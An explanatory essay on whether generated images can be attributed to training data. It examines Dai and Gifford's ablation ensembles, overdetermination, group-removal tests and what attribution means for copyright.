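A single source matters less in a larger training set, and its smaller share of the set is not the only reason. Dai and Gifford kept the share constant by dividing a collection of handwritten digits into 96 random groups and always removing one group. Removing about 85 images out of 8,192 still changed the generated pictures less than removing about three out of 256.

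Removing one artist's work from the training data can change a generated picture. The published paper shows this with a model trained on only 1,336 images. Its picture changed noticeably when all work by the 15th-century painter Robert Campin, one of two possible painters of the most similar training image, was removed. A model trained on 50,000 artworks made a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his work left that picture largely unchanged. Much of the press coverage included an illustration of one generated artwork beside the 744 versions that the model would have made without each of 744 artists. The illustration is easy to misread as proof that no artist mattered, but according to the preprint, that model also had only 1,336 training images.

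Removing a source from the training data rarely leaves a picture exactly the same. Dai and Gifford looked for unchanged pictures with an ensemble that draws digits in pure black and white, and found 14 among 3,731. Each member of this ensemble was trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a source switched off about two of the 20 members, which makes an identical picture more likely than in the other ensembles.

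### When two sources are each enough

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai explains that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. The project page for *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* goes further, concluding that no training sample "contributed significantly" to such a picture.

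The two-value model is a good place to test this. Suppose that Ann and Ben each contribute a +1 to the training data and Carl contributes a −1. The ideal denoiser is still a weighted average of the training values, with two copies of +1 to include. A run that starts at 1.5, with the same noise levels as before, ends as follows:

| Whose data are missing | Output |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.9996 |
| Ann's | 0.9974 |
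| Ben's | 0.9974 |
| Carl's | 1 |
| Ann's and Ben's | −1 |

The counterfactual radius is about 0.002, so by Dai and Gifford's measure the output is practically unattributable. But it did come from the training data, because the last step of the original run computes it as a weighted average, with 49.99% of the weight on Ann's value, 49.99% on Ben's and 0.02% on Carl's. Ann's value contributed, but removing it changes almost nothing because Ben's value takes over its weight, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small took over from the name movers.

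Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard problem for any theory that requires a cause to make a difference by itself. Dai and Gifford cite a 1973 paper by David Lewis for their test. Lewis held there that one event is a cause of a second if the second would not have happened without the first, but he denied that every cause has to meet this condition.

A small radius can also arise without overdetermination. If a model's output is the average of a million numbers in its training data, deleting any one of them hardly changes the output, even though it depends entirely on those numbers. This is not overdetermination, because no number is enough to produce the output alone or serves as a backup for another. Removing larger and larger groups would help to distinguish this case from Ann and Ben's. An average changes gradually as numbers are removed, whereas Ann and Ben's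 output stays the same until both of them are gone and then changes abruptly.

Dai and Gifford's explanation for their results is close to overdetermination. They conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread redundantly across its training data, so the rest of the data can make up for any missing part. They add that removing duplicates might then make outputs easier to attribute. They haven't tested this, but the conjecture seems to require that the training data contributed to the picture.

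The same problem affects their second measure, the false attribution rate. They matched each generated picture with the most similar training image, removed that image's source, and checked whether the image was still the closest match to the new picture. After correcting for chance changes, they counted matches that persisted as false, and the rate rose as the training sets grew. This is a useful warning that resemblance is poor evidence of dependence on one source. But the test would also count Ann's match as false, since the output stays close to her value even after it is removed.

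### Removing groups

The study removed groups in one sense, since a person's photographs, an artist's works and a random 96th of the digits are all groups. But removing groups like these would not show whether photographs of boats on lakes explain the boat. To test that, one has to remove all of those photographs together, whoever took them, and removing a random 96th of the data leaves nearly all of them in place.

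Even an artist's complete works may be the wrong group to remove. Paul Melcher, a consultant to the picture-licensing industry, objects in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources* that a work whose file is removed survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions elsewhere in the data. Dai seems to agree. When Yavuz (2026) asked him about removing all of David Hockney's work, in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, he replied that a model could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained in the training data.

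The preprint says it doesn't consider removing several sources together, and its ensembles are badly suited to doing so. If each source goes to half of the members, removing two sources switches off about three quarters of them, and removing four probably leaves only one or two of the 22. The published paper says its findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and points out that one can always attribute a picture to the entire training set.

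In one experiment in the preprint, run as a check on the method, Dai and Gifford used more meaningful groups, treating each digit and each type of clothing as one source. After they removed a class, the model generally generated that class less often, whether they switched off members of an ensemble or retrained an ordinary model. Pullovers seemed to become more common after retraining, probably because the classifier confused them with dresses and shirts. The outputs therefore depended on these groups, although Dai and Gifford counted how often each class appeared and didn't follow individual pictures.

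Stronger evidence comes from tests that Serrà et al. and Liu et al. used to compare attribution methods. They trained an ordinary diffusion model, generated 20 pictures, and used an attribution method to find the 2% of training images that seemed to matter most to each picture. They removed all of these images together, up to 40% of the data, then retrained the model from scratch and regenerated the pictures from the same noise. As a control, they removed an equal number of images at random.

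The regenerated pictures visibly changed in composition, style or content after targeted removals, but stayed almost the same after random ones. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over four measures of similarity. Each number is the probability that a picture regenerated after a targeted removal is less like its original than one regenerated after a random removal, so 0.5 means the method did no better than chance.

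| Method of choosing images | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ArtBench-10 (art) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the picture (CLIP) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| An earlier gradient method (DAS) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unlearning (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Change in the denoiser (Liu and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

These results fit with Dai and Gifford's. If removing 40% of the data at random barely alters a picture, removing one typical image can hardly matter. But some groups of images clearly do matter, so it is wrong to conclude that no part of the training data explains the picture. The tests are weaker evidence about particular images. On CIFAR-10, 2% of the training set is 1,000 images, and a change in the picture doesn't show which of them it depended on. The images removed for the other 19 pictures may also have contributed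 to the change.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, measure the influence of whole groups of training images, such as those in one artistic style. They argue that adding up scores for single images gives the wrong answer because the images' effects interact. Ann and Ben are an extreme case, since their separate effects add up to about 0.004 and their joint effect is 2. Murata and colleagues make a copy of the model unlearn the whole group, then compare how probable the generated picture is under the original and the copy. They use a lower bound on the probability because the exact value takes too long to compute. They report that this method identifies the most influential group more reliably than similarity or single-image methods, and that on CIFAR-10 it is about 100 times faster than retraining.

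For large models, retraining without a group of training examples is a weaker standard than it sounds. Murata and colleagues start each retraining from the same pretrained model, so the comparison shows only the effect of leaving the group out of the later training. The pretrained model may already have learned the same style.

### Which feature of the picture?

A distance between whole pictures can fail to reflect a change in the feature someone asked about. A small boat covers few pixels, so it could disappear without increasing the pixel distance much, while a change in the colour of the sky could increase the distance a lot without affecting the boat.

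Zhang and colleagues therefore try to attribute one factor at a time. In one experiment, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles, and then looked for the training images behind a generated red triangle. The right answer depends on the alternative being considered. Red circles should explain why the shape is red rather than blue, and blue triangles should explain why it is a triangle rather than a circle. Their method runs the network on the same noisy image under two conditions that differ only in colour or only in shape, then looks for training images that produce a similar difference in the network's activity. Among the top ten images it chose, 94% had the right colour and 92% had the right shape, compared with 37% for shape using DAS.

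This question is better than one about the whole picture, but the score is a weak test of the answer, because anyone could get 100% by picking out red shapes by eye, without using the model. Retraining the model without the chosen images and checking whether the triangle is still red would be a more convincing test.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Nobody uses Dai and Gifford's ensembles as a commercial image generator, and averaging may itself reduce the influence of a source. Let S be the average estimate of the members that saw a source and U the average of those that didn't. If the two groups are the same size, the full ensemble's estimate is (S + U)/2 and the estimate after removal is U. At any given step, removal therefore changes the estimate by (S − U)/2, half the difference between the two groups. An ordinary model has no members that missed the source, so removing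 the source might have a larger effect. But switching off half of an ensemble also causes changes unrelated to the source, and these would make the radius larger.

Dai and Gifford checked their result by retraining 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The radius again fell as the set grew, which shows that the trend isn't an artefact of the ensembles, at least for very small models of very simple pictures. The random removals by Serrà and colleagues support the trend at a larger scale, on full datasets of photographs and art, though a random sample might miss an unusual image that matters a great deal to one picture.

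Commercial generators have learned from up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest set in the study. If the trend continues, single images matter even less to the output of these generators. The trend is only an average, however, and large models occasionally produce near copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million according to earlier work that Dai and Gifford cite. A single training image may well explain such a copy. MIT's account does not address whether outputs of language models become harder to attribute in the same way.

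### What people want the answer for

In copyright disputes, people ask where a picture came from to decide whether someone copied. James Grimmelmann, a law professor whom MIT quotes, says that a reliable attribution method would show whether a resemblance comes from copying or coincidence. He says the study gives reason to doubt that such a method will work for interesting models. Dai and Gifford suggest that if an output can't be attributed, that might even count against a claim of access, which is part of showing infringement.

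That argument could go wrong in a case like Ann and Ben's. Someone could tell each of them, correctly, that the output would have been nearly the same without their work, although together they supplied almost all of it. Dai acknowledges this difficulty in his interview with Yavuz, noting that there would be no model if every artist withdrew their work.

A group explanation doesn't settle who deserves credit or payment either. *Diffusing the Creator* (2023) argues that a generated picture is primarily created by a collective, and that individuals can have stronger or weaker claims to have created it. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

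A simpler question is why the lake has a boat. To answer it, someone could train one model without any photographs of boats on lakes and another without an equal number of other lake photographs, then run both with the original prompt and seed. If the boat disappears only from the first model's picture, the boat photographs as a group explain why the original picture has a boat rather than open water, even if removing any one of them would have made no difference.
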